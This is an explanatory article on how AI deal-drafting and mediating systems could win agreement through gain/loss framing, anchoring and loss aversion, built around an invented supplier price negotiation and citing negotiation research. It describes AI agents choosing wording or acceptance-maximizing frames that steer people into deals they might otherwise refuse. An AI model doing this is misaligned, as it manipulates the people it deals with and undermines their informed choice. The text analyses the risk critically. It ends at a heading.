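# How AI proposal generators can win agreement through framing, anchoring and loss aversion instead of better terms

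## What does it mean to win agreement without better terms?

A proposal generator is an AI system that drafts deals, settlements or compromise texts for people to accept or reject. It may bargain over a price for a company, suggest a settlement to two parties in a lawsuit, or write a statement that a divided group could sign. AI is now common enough in dispute resolution that the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution and a partner body have issued guidance for judges, attorneys, mediators and arbitrators on how to use it (UMass Amherst, 2026).

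Some generators write several drafts of a proposal and choose among them partly with an acceptance model, which is trained on human decisions to predict how likely a person is to accept each draft. People react to both the terms of a proposal and its presentation. The terms are what each side gives and gets under the deal. The presentation is the wording, the comparisons shown, the order of the points, the opening numbers and the timing. Either can raise the predicted probability of acceptance. When the presentation alone raises it, the system has won agreement without better terms.

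In a price negotiation, terms are fairly easy to separate from presentation because they consist of a price, a quantity, a delivery date and a few conditions. The two are harder to separate in a compromise statement, because people sign the wording itself. The terms of a statement are the positions and commitments its signatories take on, and its presentation is its tone, its order and its choice among phrases that commit them to the same thing. Substituting a vaguer phrase that drops a commitment changes the terms, even if the edit looks small.

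### An invented price negotiation

Suppose a supplier sells goods to a manufacturer for 100 per unit, under a contract that is about to end. The supplier's best other buyer would pay 90. The manufacturer has an AI buying agent negotiate the renewal, so the manufacturer is the agent's principal, the party it acts for. The manufacturer values the goods at 110 per unit, but the supplier doesn't know this. The agent knows that the supplier could get only 90 elsewhere, and it offers 94.

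A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal. Negotiation textbooks call the best such option the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA. The supplier's is a sale at 90, so it prefers any price above 90 to no deal. The manufacturer is better off buying the goods at any price below 110 than going without them. Both sides therefore prefer a deal at any price between 90 and 110 to no deal. These prices form the range of possible agreement, which includes 94.

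The agent can truthfully describe its offer to the supplier as "6 below your current price" or as "4 above your best alternative". The goods and the money are the same either way, but the first description presents 94 as a loss from 100, and the second presents it as a gain over 90. A person's reference point is the level against which they count an outcome as a gain or a loss, and a frame is a presentation that suggests one reference point rather than another for the same terms. People tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion, so the supplier is more likely to accept the offer under the second description.

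The credit card industry once sought a label of this kind. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) recounts the case, which came from the economist Richard Thaler. In a debate about passing card-processing costs on to consumers, the industry's representatives asked for the price difference to be called a "cash discount" rather than a "credit-card surcharge". Customers would pay less in cash than by card under either label, but they are less willing to accept a surcharge than to forgo a discount. Tversky and Kahneman described the framing effects in their own experiments as large and systematic, "although by no means universal". People with a definite preference, they wrote, would want it not to depend on the frame, but are normally unaware that another frame might have reversed it. A supplier who reads only "4 above your best alternative" would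 likewise normally be unaware that a different description of the same offer might have changed their decision.

If the supplier refuses and the talks stop, the negotiation has ended without a deal, which is called an impasse. Impasses are common. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022) cites an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations, 55% of which ended in impasse. In the paper's own survey, respondents reported that 29% of their most recent negotiations had ended that way. In some of those cases, no price would have suited both sides. Talks can also fail when a deal is possible, because a seller may break off to look tough to the rest of the market, or one party may misread what the other would accept. When Schweinsberg and colleagues asked people about their latest failed negotiation, 44% described an impasse that neither side wanted, 39% one that only one side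 wanted, and 17% one that both wanted.

Proposal generators are worth building partly because a system that finds deals people can live with would prevent some of the unwanted impasses. The other impasses are a reason to be careful about using acceptance as a measure of success, since a poor agreement can be worse than none. The review describes an "agreement bias", in which negotiators settle even though they have a better alternative. Researchers may also underrate this problem because of the exercises they use. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched more than 175 teaching and research exercises and found 3,055 uses of words for agreement against 232 for impasse. Many exercises also have a much wider range of possible agreement than car or house sales do. When the range is wide, almost any price is better than no deal and a persuasive presentation mostly changes how the two sides share the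 gain, but when it is narrow, a small push can lead a party to accept a deal worse than its alternative.

### Three ways to raise acceptance

Suppose the acceptance model predicts that the supplier is unlikely to accept the offer of 94. The agent can improve the terms by raising the price to 97, at its principal's expense, or by keeping the price and promising payment on delivery instead of after sixty days. If prompt cash matters more to the supplier than the delay matters to the manufacturer, the second change increases the deal's combined value to the two companies. Much of a negotiator's work is looking for trades like this.

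The agent can also give the supplier relevant information. For example, if the supplier worries about late payment, the agent can show five years of invoices that the manufacturer paid on time. The terms do not change, but the supplier now has a more accurate idea of what they are worth. If this makes the supplier more likely to accept, it does so for a reason the supplier could state and defend.

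The agent can also keep the price and the facts the same but replace "6 below your current price" with "4 above your best alternative". The presentation effect is the change in acceptance when the presentation changes and the terms stay fixed.

The border between the last two ways depends partly on the reader. "4 above your best alternative" informs a sales manager who had forgotten about the other buyer, but it only moves the attention of one who already has all three numbers from one number to another. Accurate information can also steer people through which facts are selected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of nutrition labels, which may lead shoppers to choose food for health rather than taste merely by putting those facts in front of them. An agent that always mentions the 90 and never the 100 is selecting facts in the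 same way.

None of this is lying in the usual sense. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling someone something you believe to be false, with the aim that they believe it. Both descriptions of the 94 are true, as the agent's records show. The agent would be lying if it said "My other supplier has quoted 92" when no such quote existed.

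Paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, falls between lying and merely changing the frame. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate, Claire. During salary talks, the recruiter tells her that the job drew more than 100 résumés and that the ten strongest applicants got interviews. Both statements are true, but they lead Claire to believe that the recruiter has other good candidates. In the paper's experiments, negotiators who paltered tended to claim more value than those who told the truth, but they also ran a higher risk of impasse and of damage to their reputations. The palterers pointed to the truth of their statements, but their counterparts judged them by the impression those statements had left.

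A frame can work as a palter. If "4 above your best alternative" leads the supplier to think that the manufacturer has little room to go higher, the supplier has formed a false belief about a buyer who would still gain at 109. But a frame can also work without creating a false belief. The supplier may know that the current price is 100, that the other buyer pays 90 and that the offer is 94, draw no wrong conclusion from any of it, and still be readier to sign after one description of the offer than after the other. A reviewer who checks the agent's messages for false statements will pass both versions. Nor can anyone help this supplier by supplying a missing fact, as they could help the victim of a lie, because the supplier already has all the facts. The most anyone can do is give the supplier the other description.

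Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends, and many definitions of manipulation also depend on intention. These definitions are hard to apply to a proposal generator, which may send a sentence simply because it scored highest. People disagree about whether such a system has beliefs or intentions. Researchers can measure the presentation effect without settling that dispute by presenting the same terms in two ways and counting how many people accept each version.

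Whether it is wrong to change the frame is a separate question. Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, and they disagree about where framing belongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a surgeon who tells patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate because they seem more likely to consent than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. Some writers defend the surgeon by arguing that no neutral wording exists, since a doctor has to give one figure or the other, or put one first when giving both. The buying agent could make the same defence, because even a bare "94" will probably remind the supplier of the 100 it gets today.

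The entry replies with the analogy of a packed subway car. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not entitle a man to shove a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes. Likewise, the agent is excused for using some frame because it cannot avoid one, but that does not settle whether it may choose a frame for its power to win agreement.

### One side's agent and the neutral mediator

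The buying agent works only for its principal, which gains from a low price and gets nothing from an impasse, so the agent's task is to find the lowest price the supplier will still accept. Raising the offer from 94 to 97 costs the principal money on every unit, while rewording the offer of 94 costs almost nothing. To the extent that wording persuades the supplier, the agent can use it instead of a higher price. At 94 the supplier still does better than with its other buyer, but it gives up the chance to bargain for a price above 94.

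A mediator has no such interest in the price. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005) define mediation as a process in which an impartial third party helps the parties communicate and negotiate, and promotes their voluntary decisions. A proposal generator in that role would propose a price to both the supplier and the manufacturer, and each would have to accept it. It would gain nothing from a price of 94 rather than 104. But if its developers train it or judge it by how many of its proposals people accept, it can raise its score by comparing the price with whichever figure makes it look best to each side, 90 for the supplier and 110 for the manufacturer. Such a system favours neither party and tells no lie, but it may still lead one of them to accept a deal they would have refused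 if it had been described differently.

Human mediators face the same temptation, and their profession has rules against acting on it. Under the Model Standards, a mediator must not undermine the parties' free and informed choice to achieve "higher settlement rates", earn larger fees or satisfy court staff who apply pressure. Nor should a mediator agree to a fee that depends on the result or the size of the settlement. Training a mediating system to maximize acceptances creates an incentive similar to that of such a fee.

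A neutral's choice of words may also influence people more than an opponent's. The American Bar Association's *A Lawyer’s Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications* (Formal Opinion 518, 2025) holds lawyers who mediate to a stricter standard than lawyers who negotiate for a client. A client's lawyer may play down the client's willingness to compromise or overstate the strength of the case, but a lawyer-mediator may not tell a party "this is the best offer the opposing party will make" knowing that this is false. The association's ethics committee reasoned that people expect puffery from the other side and discount it, but have less reason to be on guard with a neutral. The opinion rests on professional judgement rather than measurements and mainly concerns false and misleading statements, but its reasoning also applies to framing. A supplier who reads "4 above your best alternative" in a message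 from the buyer's agent can ask why the buyer chose that comparison, whereas the same words from a mediator look like an impartial assessment.

The committee also told mediators to avoid "any inappropriate gloss" when they describe one party's position to the other. Waldman (2026), in *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, takes this to rule out making a position more persuasive "through strategic reframing". She tests the opinion against a trick that training programmes teach. People often think less of an idea when they know it came from their opponent, so a party with a promising idea asks the mediator to present it as the mediator's own. Only the apparent author of the terms changes. This may well help both parties, because a sound proposal is less likely to be rejected over its source. Waldman thinks mediators now have to consider whether their answers shade into a white lie.

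Waldman's main disagreement with the committee is about the purpose of a mediator. According to the American Bar Association, a lawyer-mediator's role is to help the parties resolve their dispute, regardless of either party's interests. Waldman objects that this reduces the mediator to a functionary who cares only about closure, when mediation should leave both parties better off than they would be without a settlement. A mediating system with acceptance as its only target fits the role she objects to, because its score rises just as much when a party accepts a deal that is worse than its outside option.

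## How do reference points and loss aversion change which deals people accept?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people respond to changes from a reference point rather than to final amounts, so the supplier may answer the agent's two descriptions of 94 differently.

### The value function

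The theory's value function converts an outcome into the subjective value a person places on it. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) describe its shape in words. It takes gains and losses as its input instead of total wealth, it flattens as the gain or loss grows, and it is considerably steeper for losses than for gains. For an outcome that differs from the reference point by x, the usual formula is:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

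v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

For the supplier, x is the price on offer minus the reference point, which is the price it compares the offer with. The exponent α, normally between 0 and 1, produces diminishing sensitivity, so going from a gain of 0 to a gain of 10 adds more value than going from 100 to 110. The loss weight λ (lambda) is how heavily a loss counts relative to a gain of the same size. A person with a λ of 1 weighs the two equally, and one with a λ above 1 is loss averse.

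The simplest version sets α to 1, which removes the curve, and λ to 2. If the supplier compares the offer of 94 with its current price of 100, x is −6 and the offer is worth −12. If it compares the offer with the 90 it could get from the other buyer, x is 4 and the offer is worth +4. If the supplier kept comparing offers with 100, raising the offer to 97 would only improve its value from −12 to −6, and the agent would have to offer 104 to reach +4.

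Diminishing sensitivity matters less for such small differences, but its effect is clear when the sums vary in size. *Negotiating Rationally* (Neale and Bazerman, 1992) describes two questions that Russo and Schoemaker put to managers. About 90% said they would walk two blocks to save $30 on a $70 watch, but only about 50% said they would do so to save $30 on an $800 video camera. The walk and the saving were the same, so a manager who thinks $30 is worth the walk in one case should think so in the other.

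### Accepting now or holding out

The −12 and the +4 are the values of the offer alone. The supplier can also value refusing it, which means selling to the other buyer at 90. Measured from 100, that sale is a loss of 10, worth −20, which is worse than −12. Measured from 90, it is worth 0, which is worse than +4. A supplier who made this comparison carefully would take the 94 under either description.

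The frame can still change the decision if the supplier turns down an offer that looks like a loss without comparing it to the outside option. It can also change the decision of a supplier who does think about refusing, because a refusal seldom leads straight to the outside option. Refusing is a gamble, since the supplier may hope the buyer will come back with a better offer.

People are more willing to gamble when a choice is framed as a loss than when it is framed as a gain. Neale and Bazerman describe a choice between two plans for a car manufacturer that is about to close three plants and cut 6,000 jobs. One plan saves one plant and 2,000 jobs for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all the plants and jobs and a two-thirds chance of saving none. About 76% of managers chose the certain plan when the descriptions mentioned only what would be saved, but about 22% did when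 they mentioned only what would be lost. They apply this to negotiation, where they consider a settlement the safe choice and holding out for further concessions the risky one.

The value function reproduces this pattern for the supplier. Suppose a refusal has a 40% chance of getting the supplier its old price of 100 and a 60% chance of ending the talks, after which it sells at 90. The average is 94, the same as the offer. Assume that α is 0.9, which gives the function a slight curve, that λ is still 2, and that the supplier judges the probabilities correctly, which prospect theory says people often don't. With a reference point of 100, accepting is worth about −10.0 and holding out about −9.5, so the supplier holds out. With a reference point of 90, accepting is worth about 3.5 and holding out about 3.2, so the supplier signs. The margins are small because the gamble's average equals the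 offer, but changing the reference point reverses the decision even though the deal is the same.

The curve alone produces this reversal, without loss aversion. All three prices are at or below a reference point of 100, and at or above one of 90, so changing λ would not alter either choice. Loss aversion affects the choice when the possible prices fall on both sides of the reference point. For example, if a supplier comes to regard the 94 as already its own, holding out offers a 40% chance of gaining 6 and a 60% chance of losing 4. With λ at 2 and no curve, the gamble is worth −2.4, compared with 0 for accepting, so the supplier has a reason to sign. With λ at 1, both options would be worth 0 and it would not have that reason.

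### Several reference points in one negotiation

A real supplier has more than two possible reference points. Neale and Bazerman list five for a person negotiating a salary: the current salary, the company's first offer, the least the person would accept, an estimate of the most the company would pay, and the person's own opening request. The same salary can be a gain compared with the first of these and a loss compared with the last. In their example, employees who earn $15 an hour have demanded a $4 raise. A proposed raise of $2 is a gain of $2 over their current wage but a loss of $2 from their demand.

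Expectations can also serve as reference points. In another of their examples, an employee who expects a $5,000 raise gets $3,500 and complains that this is unfair, although the average raise that year was only $2,000. People also expect different sellers to charge different prices. Executives at a training programme said how much they would pay for a bottle of beer that a friend would bring back to the beach. The average was $7.83 if it came from a fancy resort hotel and $4.10 if it came from a run-down grocery store, though they would drink the same beer in the same place.

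Ownership also quickly sets a reference point. In one experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave a third of the participants a coffee mug worth about $5 and asked what price they would sell it for. Another third, the "choosers", had no mug and stated how much money they would take instead of one. Both groups were choosing between a mug and cash. According to Neale and Bazerman, the median owner asked for $7.12, while the median chooser would take $3.12. The remaining participants, who could buy a mug, valued it at $2.88. Economists call this gap between owners and others the endowment effect, and the usual explanation is that owners count handing over the mug as a loss.

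The supplier has owned a price of 100 in much the same sense for the length of the contract, so 100 is probably the comparison that comes to mind unprompted. The agent's "4 above your best alternative" has to compete with it. An offer that is a gain by one comparison and a loss by another could plausibly produce mixed feelings, a term in the title of Kahneman's 1992 paper on this subject, "Reference Points, Anchors, Norms, and Mixed Feelings". An opening number can also act as an anchor and pull a counteroffer towards itself, whether or not anyone treats it as the line between gain and loss. *The Effects of Anchor Points and Reference Points on Negotiation Process and Outcome* (Kristensen and Gärling, 1997) treats anchors and reference points as separate influences.

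Loss aversion also distorts how negotiators see each other's concessions. Suppose the supplier asks for 100, a human buyer offers 94, and they meet at 97, so each has moved by 3. With a λ of 2, each counts its own move as −6 and the other's as +3, and believes it has given twice as much as it got. Livneh (2020), in *Overcoming the Loss Aversion Obstacle in Negotiation*, identifies this as a reason parties struggle to reach agreement by trading concessions.

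No exchange on price alone can look fair to two such people, because each wants to receive at least twice what they give, and one side gains exactly what the other gives up. An exchange that covers several issues can look fair to both. If prompt payment is worth 4 per unit to the supplier and delaying it is worth only 1 to the manufacturer, the manufacturer can give up the delay for a price cut of 2, and each side receives twice what it gives. Livneh discusses remedies like this, which change the content of the agreement, as well as remedies that only change its presentation.

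### Gain and loss frames at the bargaining table

In one of the classic 1985 bargaining experiments on framing, Neale and Bazerman had people play management and labour negotiators in a dispute over five issues. They told half of them that any concession from their initial offer would be a loss to the people they represented, and the other half that any improvement on the current contract would be a gain. Negotiators given the loss frame conceded less, reached fewer agreements and thought the outcomes less fair than those given the gain frame.

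Bazerman, Magliozzi and Neale studied the same question in a simulated market, where each negotiator could make many deals. In a problem of this type, a refrigerator wholesaler has a sale worth $8,000, and the buyer wants the wholesaler to pay $2,000 of expenses such as shipping. Cutting the expenses below $2,000 is the same task as raising the net profit above $6,000. Participants whose instructions were written in terms of profit conceded more than those whose instructions were written in terms of expenses, and completed significantly more transactions. Their total profit was higher as a result, but participants with the expense frame made more profit per deal on average.

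Neale and Bazerman read the two experiments as evidence that a gain frame makes people more willing to settle. In the market experiment, a gain frame helped people who could make up for thin margins with more deals. The supplier has only one contract to renew, which suggests that it would accept a lower margin and get only a lower risk of an impasse in return.

Neither experiment quite matches the supplier's situation. The experimenters' instructions told participants what would count as a loss for the people they represented, so the instructions may have changed the participants' goals as well as how they saw those goals. The supplier would get its frame from the other side's agent, which it has good reason to distrust.

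Neale and Bazerman nevertheless advise negotiators to do what the buying agent does. They write that a negotiator who wants an opponent to concede should stress the risk of turning down a sure thing and choose comparisons that show what the opponent stands to gain. They also tell negotiators not to be persuaded when an opponent does the same to them.

They recommend that a manager who steps into a dispute between colleagues meet each side separately and give each its own favourable comparison, because a comparison that makes a proposal look like a gain to one side will often make it look like a loss to the other. A mediating system could do the same by sending each side a separate message.

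### Offering and requesting

A frame need not mention a comparison. A seller can offer a car for €12,000 or request €12,000 for the car. Trötschel, Loschelder and colleagues (2015), in *Procedural Frames in Negotiations*, argued that the first wording draws attention to the car, which the seller gives up, and the second to the money, which the buyer gives up. They predicted that the person whose property is in focus would see the deal more as a loss and concede less, and tested this in eight experiments. Majer (2017), a co-author, reprinted the paper in a dissertation, *On Losing Grip and Keeping Sight*.

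The supplier's position most resembles that of 87 students who judged proposals from an invented counterpart. The students imagined they were moving house and buying or selling four used appliances. All saw the same prices, from €130 to €270. Some sellers read that the buyer "offers a price of €160 for the refrigerator", and others that the buyer "requests the refrigerator for a price of €160". The students rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to concede, how good the proposal was and how inclined they were to accept it. Offers averaged 4.47 and requests 3.59, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Among sellers alone, the averages were 3.73 and 2.82.

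This result implies that the agent should write "we offer 94 per unit for your goods" rather than "we would like your goods at 94 per unit". But the students were rating imaginary deals, and a higher rating may not mean they would sign a real one.

The framing has the opposite effect on the person who makes the proposal. Another 93 students named prices for the same appliances. Sellers asked for €244 on average when they completed a sentence that began by offering the appliance, and €208 when they completed a request for money. Buyers bid €148 when they offered money and €168 when they requested the appliance. A buyer who says "I offer" therefore tends to concede less while making the seller more willing to concede.

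The team then had people bargain face to face with part of their own pay at stake. In 36 pairs, a buyer and a seller of oranges divided a profit of €1.80. When buyers offered money and sellers requested it, the buyers took €1.18 and the sellers €0.62. When sellers offered oranges and buyers requested them, the split was much closer, at €0.94 for the buyers and €0.86 for the sellers. People who made offers gave up about €0.08 per proposal, compared with about €0.16 for people who made requests.

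In the last experiment, a change in word order was enough to change the outcome. Thirty-five pairs played the managers of two zoos and exchanged animals through a computer form that listed one zoo's animals before the other's. Managers whose animals came first ended up with about €290 more, out of a total value of €5,660, than managers whose animals came second. The managers listed first also reported thinking more about the animals they would lose, and a statistical analysis linked this focus to their smaller concessions. Majer and co-authors took this as direct evidence that attention to losses drives the effect, although participants described their thoughts only after the bargaining.

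These experiments also help explain why sellers held out for more in the mug experiment, while buyers usually do better in laboratory markets where neither side has more power. This may be because mug studies drew attention to the mug, which the seller gives up, whereas bargaining studies had people haggle over money, which the buyer gives up. Trötschel and colleagues tested this by having 44 pairs negotiate either the price or the number of oranges, with the other fixed. Sellers made €0.63 when they negotiated the price and €0.78 when they negotiated the quantity. Buyers still made more than sellers in both versions, so the focus explains only part of their advantage.

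All eight experiments had small samples, and most participants were students. One experiment with 26 pairs of fourth-grade children, who traded fantasy cards, pointed in the expected direction but fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiments show that wording can move money from one side to the other. Because every adult pair that bargained reached an agreement, the experiments cannot show whether wording saves deals that would have failed. Trötschel and colleagues thought stronger resistance to conceding might lead to more impasses or push people to look for better trades, but they left the question open.

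### How large is the loss weight?

The λ of 2 in the supplier's calculation is close to the average in published research. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles from 1992 to 2017 in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of the studies' designs were strongly associated with the size of the estimates.

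Two earlier meta-analyses give lower figures. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares the result with both of them and with Tversky and Kahneman's own 1992 estimate. Neumann and Böckenholt used 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands and got 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart used 17 studies of gambles with a possible gain and a possible loss and got 1.31. The table applies each figure to the offer of 94, again without the curve.

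| Source of the estimate | λ | Value of 94 against 100 | Distance from +4, its value against 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 2.25 | −13.5 | 17.5 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | −11.7 | 15.7 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, higher estimate | 1.73 | −10.4 | 14.4 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, lower estimate | 1.49 | −8.9 | 12.9 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 1.31 | −7.9 | 11.9 |
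| No loss aversion | 1 | −6.0 | 10.0 |

Even without loss aversion, the offer is worth −6 by one comparison and +4 by the other. Loss aversion widens this gap, but most of it comes from the change of reference point. Whether an agent's reframing works therefore depends less on the exact value of λ than on whether the supplier adopts the comparison the agent suggests.

Some psychologists doubt that λ is a stable trait. Walasek and Stewart argued in 2015 that it depends on the range of amounts people see in an experiment. Their participants looked loss averse when the possible gains ranged higher than the possible losses, as in many standard designs, but the effect disappeared or reversed when the ranges changed. André and de Langhe replied in 2021 that the groups had faced different gambles, and found no evidence of a reversal when they compared only the gambles the groups had in common.

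Gal and Rucker argued more broadly in 2018 that losses do not generally outweigh gains, and that inertia explains much of what researchers attribute to loss aversion. People who own a mug may keep it because they see no strong reason to trade. Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 that loss aversion varies with people's knowledge and experience but still appears in large samples. Inertia is a good rival explanation for the mugs but a weaker one for the appliance ratings, because sellers who read an offer and sellers who read a request owned the same things and would have had to take the same action to accept.

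Prospect theory as a whole has held up fairly well. In 2020 Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the choice problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper in 19 countries and reproduced most of the results, though often with smaller effects. But those problems were hypothetical gambles, with no opponent who might have chosen the wording to influence the choice.

People also differ widely in how loss averse they are. In three surveys of representative samples of Americans, with 3,000 participants in total and real money at stake, about half were willing to take gambles that would lose money on average. Earlier work, mostly with students in laboratories, had suggested that 70–90% of people were loss averse. In the surveys, loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, so a supplier cannot assume that a clever sales manager is immune to it.

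## How far do anchors move a deal, and when do they backfire?

So far the buying agent has opened with 94, the price it hopes to pay. It could instead open at 85, wait for the supplier to object, and then raise its offer to 94. The final offer would have the same terms, so opening at 85 changes only the presentation. The supplier has no reason to accept 85 when another buyer pays 90. But the 85 may still act as an anchor, lowering the supplier's counteroffer or making 94 look better.

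### Why an early number pulls later ones

Orr and Guthrie's *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* describes how Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. They estimated 25% after seeing a 10 and 45% after seeing a 65.

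One explanation is insufficient adjustment. People start from the number they have seen, move away from it in the direction that seems right, and stop at the first figure that seems plausible. A supplier who considers any request from 98 to 106 reasonable will, if it starts from 85, adjust upward and stop near 98.

The other main explanation is selective accessibility, which means that a number brings to mind the facts that fit it. To judge whether 85 could be right, the supplier thinks of its spare capacity, weak demand and the other buyer's 90. It rejects the 85, but those facts are still on its mind when it works out a counteroffer. Strack and Mussweiler found support for this by asking people whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres. The question shifted later estimates of the gate's height much more than estimates of its width. If only the number had stuck in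 people's heads, it should have affected both equally.

An opening offer can also work as a signal. The supplier may take the 85 to mean that the manufacturer has found a cheaper source or is prepared to walk away. If the supplier asks for less as a result, it is acting on a reasonable inference, even if that inference is false.

### The size of the effect

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combines 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. It reports most results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A positive figure favors the person who makes the offer. The last column of the table gives the lowest figure after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect.

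| Comparison | Number of effects | Average | Lowest corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the deal to those who offer first rather than second | 80 | g = 0.42 | −0.13 |
| Correlation between first offer and final agreement | 53 | r = 0.62 | r = 0.37 |
| Value of the deal after an ambitious rather than a moderate first offer | 187 | g = 1.14 | 0.32 |
| Deals reached after an ambitious first offer | 13 | g = −0.42 | no bias found |
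| Recipient's satisfaction after an ambitious first offer | 41 | g = −0.40 | −0.34 |

The benefit of going first, by itself, is doubtful because three of the four corrected estimates are close to zero. In Cotter and Henley's 2008 study, where people bargained ten times, those who went first did slightly better in the first round and slightly worse in each of the other nine. The size of the opening number has a more reliable effect.

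The correlation of 0.62 overstates the influence of the opening number if negotiators with good alternatives both open ambitiously and settle well. Experiments where researchers choose the opening number avoid this problem, and they produced the average effect of 1.14. The size of that effect depends on how far apart the researchers set the two numbers. Petrowsky and colleagues estimate that each percentage point of difference adds about 0.045, so a 10% gap gives about 0.45. By that rule, opening at 91 instead of 94 would have an effect of only 0.15, and opening at 85 nearly 0.5. The range of possible agreement starts at 90, so the anchor would have little effect unless the agent opened with an offer the supplier was bound to refuse.

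Two decades earlier, Orr and Guthrie had found a correlation of 0.497 between early numbers and outcomes in 16 articles. They counted first offers and other early numbers, such as tips about the opponent's alternative. They wrote that each extra dollar in the opening offer goes with about fifty cents more in the final price. A correlation supports that reading only if opening and final prices vary by the same amount. The squared correlation is a safer guide, and implies that early numbers accounted for about a quarter of the variation in outcomes.

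Their paper is still useful on who resists anchors. The correlation was 0.54 when negotiators had little other information and 0.38 when they knew something about the other side's position. It was 0.51 for novices and 0.37 for people with professional experience. The margins of error overlap, but an experienced supplier with a firm bid of 90 in hand is probably harder to anchor than the average participant. Nearly all the effects in the newer meta-analysis also come from laboratories, classrooms or imagined scenarios, and only six of its 90 studies registered their hypotheses in advance.

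### Anchoring or signalling?

A real opening offer can both anchor and signal, so its effect on price does not show which of the two caused it. De Haan and Linde (2022), in *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining*, separated them in an experiment with 462 participants in Maastricht, who bargained for money in groups of three. In each group, a producer with a secret production cost named a price for a good, and a retailer who knew what the good would sell for in the shop accepted or refused. A second retailer shared the first one's profit but had no say in the decision.

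Before naming a price, most producers had to say whether they would ask for more or less than a number between 0 and 1,100. In one version a computer drew the number at random, so it carried no information. In another the passive retailer, who wanted a low price, chose it before learning the shop price and so knew nothing useful. In a third the passive retailer knew the shop price, and in a fourth the retailer who would accept or refuse chose the number. The number should have had more influence in the later versions if producers treated it as a signal, and less influence when a person chose it if they were on guard against manipulation.

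Neither happened. Each extra point in the random number raised the producer's price by about 0.22, and the effect of numbers chosen by people was not significantly different. At that rate, the agent would have to lower its opening by 10 to bring the supplier's counteroffer down by about 2. Producers who were more swayed by random numbers in a separate set of general-knowledge questions were also more swayed in the bargaining, which suggests the same habit of mind was at work.

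The retailers who chose the numbers did not earn more than retailers who could not choose them. De Haan and Linde think the retailers who chose did not realise how a low number could help them.

Each version had only about 30 producers, so the margin of error is wide. The data are consistent with a number from the deciding retailer having an extra effect of up to 0.37 per point, more than the whole effect of the random number. The retailers' numbers also weren't binding. A real opening offer can commit a negotiator to a hard line because backing down from it is embarrassing, and this experiment barely tested that.

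Experiments with actual offers suggest that signals play a larger role. Petrowsky and colleagues ran two online experiments with a total of 2,121 participants. In the first, participants played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Participants predicted how likely the talks were to fail and rated the relationship, then made up to four counteroffers to a scripted seller who never moved. The second experiment used the same design for a negotiation about a café, with several issues to settle.

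Higher openings drew higher counteroffers in both the plant and café negotiations. Buyers of the plant also saw an ambitious seller as more powerful. This impression accounted for 44% of the variation in their final counteroffers that the measured mechanisms could explain, compared with 19% for insufficient adjustment and 17% for selective accessibility. In the café negotiation, perceived power accounted for only 12%.

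The paper's abstract attributes the counteroffers to selective accessibility, but the detailed results fit this poorly. Buyers who reported thinking more about the plant's benefits offered more. However, higher openings made buyers report thinking about those benefits less, so this cannot explain why higher openings raised their counteroffers. Perhaps the high prices annoyed them too much. Buyers also answered these questions after the bargaining, and people may not be good at reporting what came to mind. Together, the two papers suggest that a number has some influence even when it is meaningless, and that a genuine offer also acts as a signal, at least when price is the only issue.

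### Why the effects shrink as issues multiply

In the meta-analysis, first offers correlated with outcomes at 0.67 when one side's gain was always the other's loss, and at 0.42 when the two sides could make trades or shared some interests. The effect declined unevenly as the number of issues rose. Across all measures of deal value, it averaged 1.17 with one issue, 0.35 with two and 0.71 with three or more, though only five studies had two issues. In the experiments, each step up in the seller's opening offer raised the final counteroffer by 0.50 standard deviations for the plant and 0.38 for the café.

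A supplier who wants more money can only ask for a higher number when price is the sole issue, but in a deal with several issues it can leave the price near the anchor and ask for prompt payment or a longer contract instead. Judging what opening would be ambitious but credible is also harder when it has to cover four or five issues.

An opening package also gives away information. If the agent offers 94 with payment on delivery, the supplier learns that the manufacturer does not much mind paying early, and can keep that concession while still arguing about the price. In a 2016 experiment by Loschelder and colleagues, self-interested negotiators whose first offers revealed their priorities did far worse than those who went second (g = −1.58). Petrowsky and colleagues found no such disadvantage on average, so a complex negotiation usually weakens the benefit of an ambitious opening without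 reversing it.

### What an ambitious opening costs

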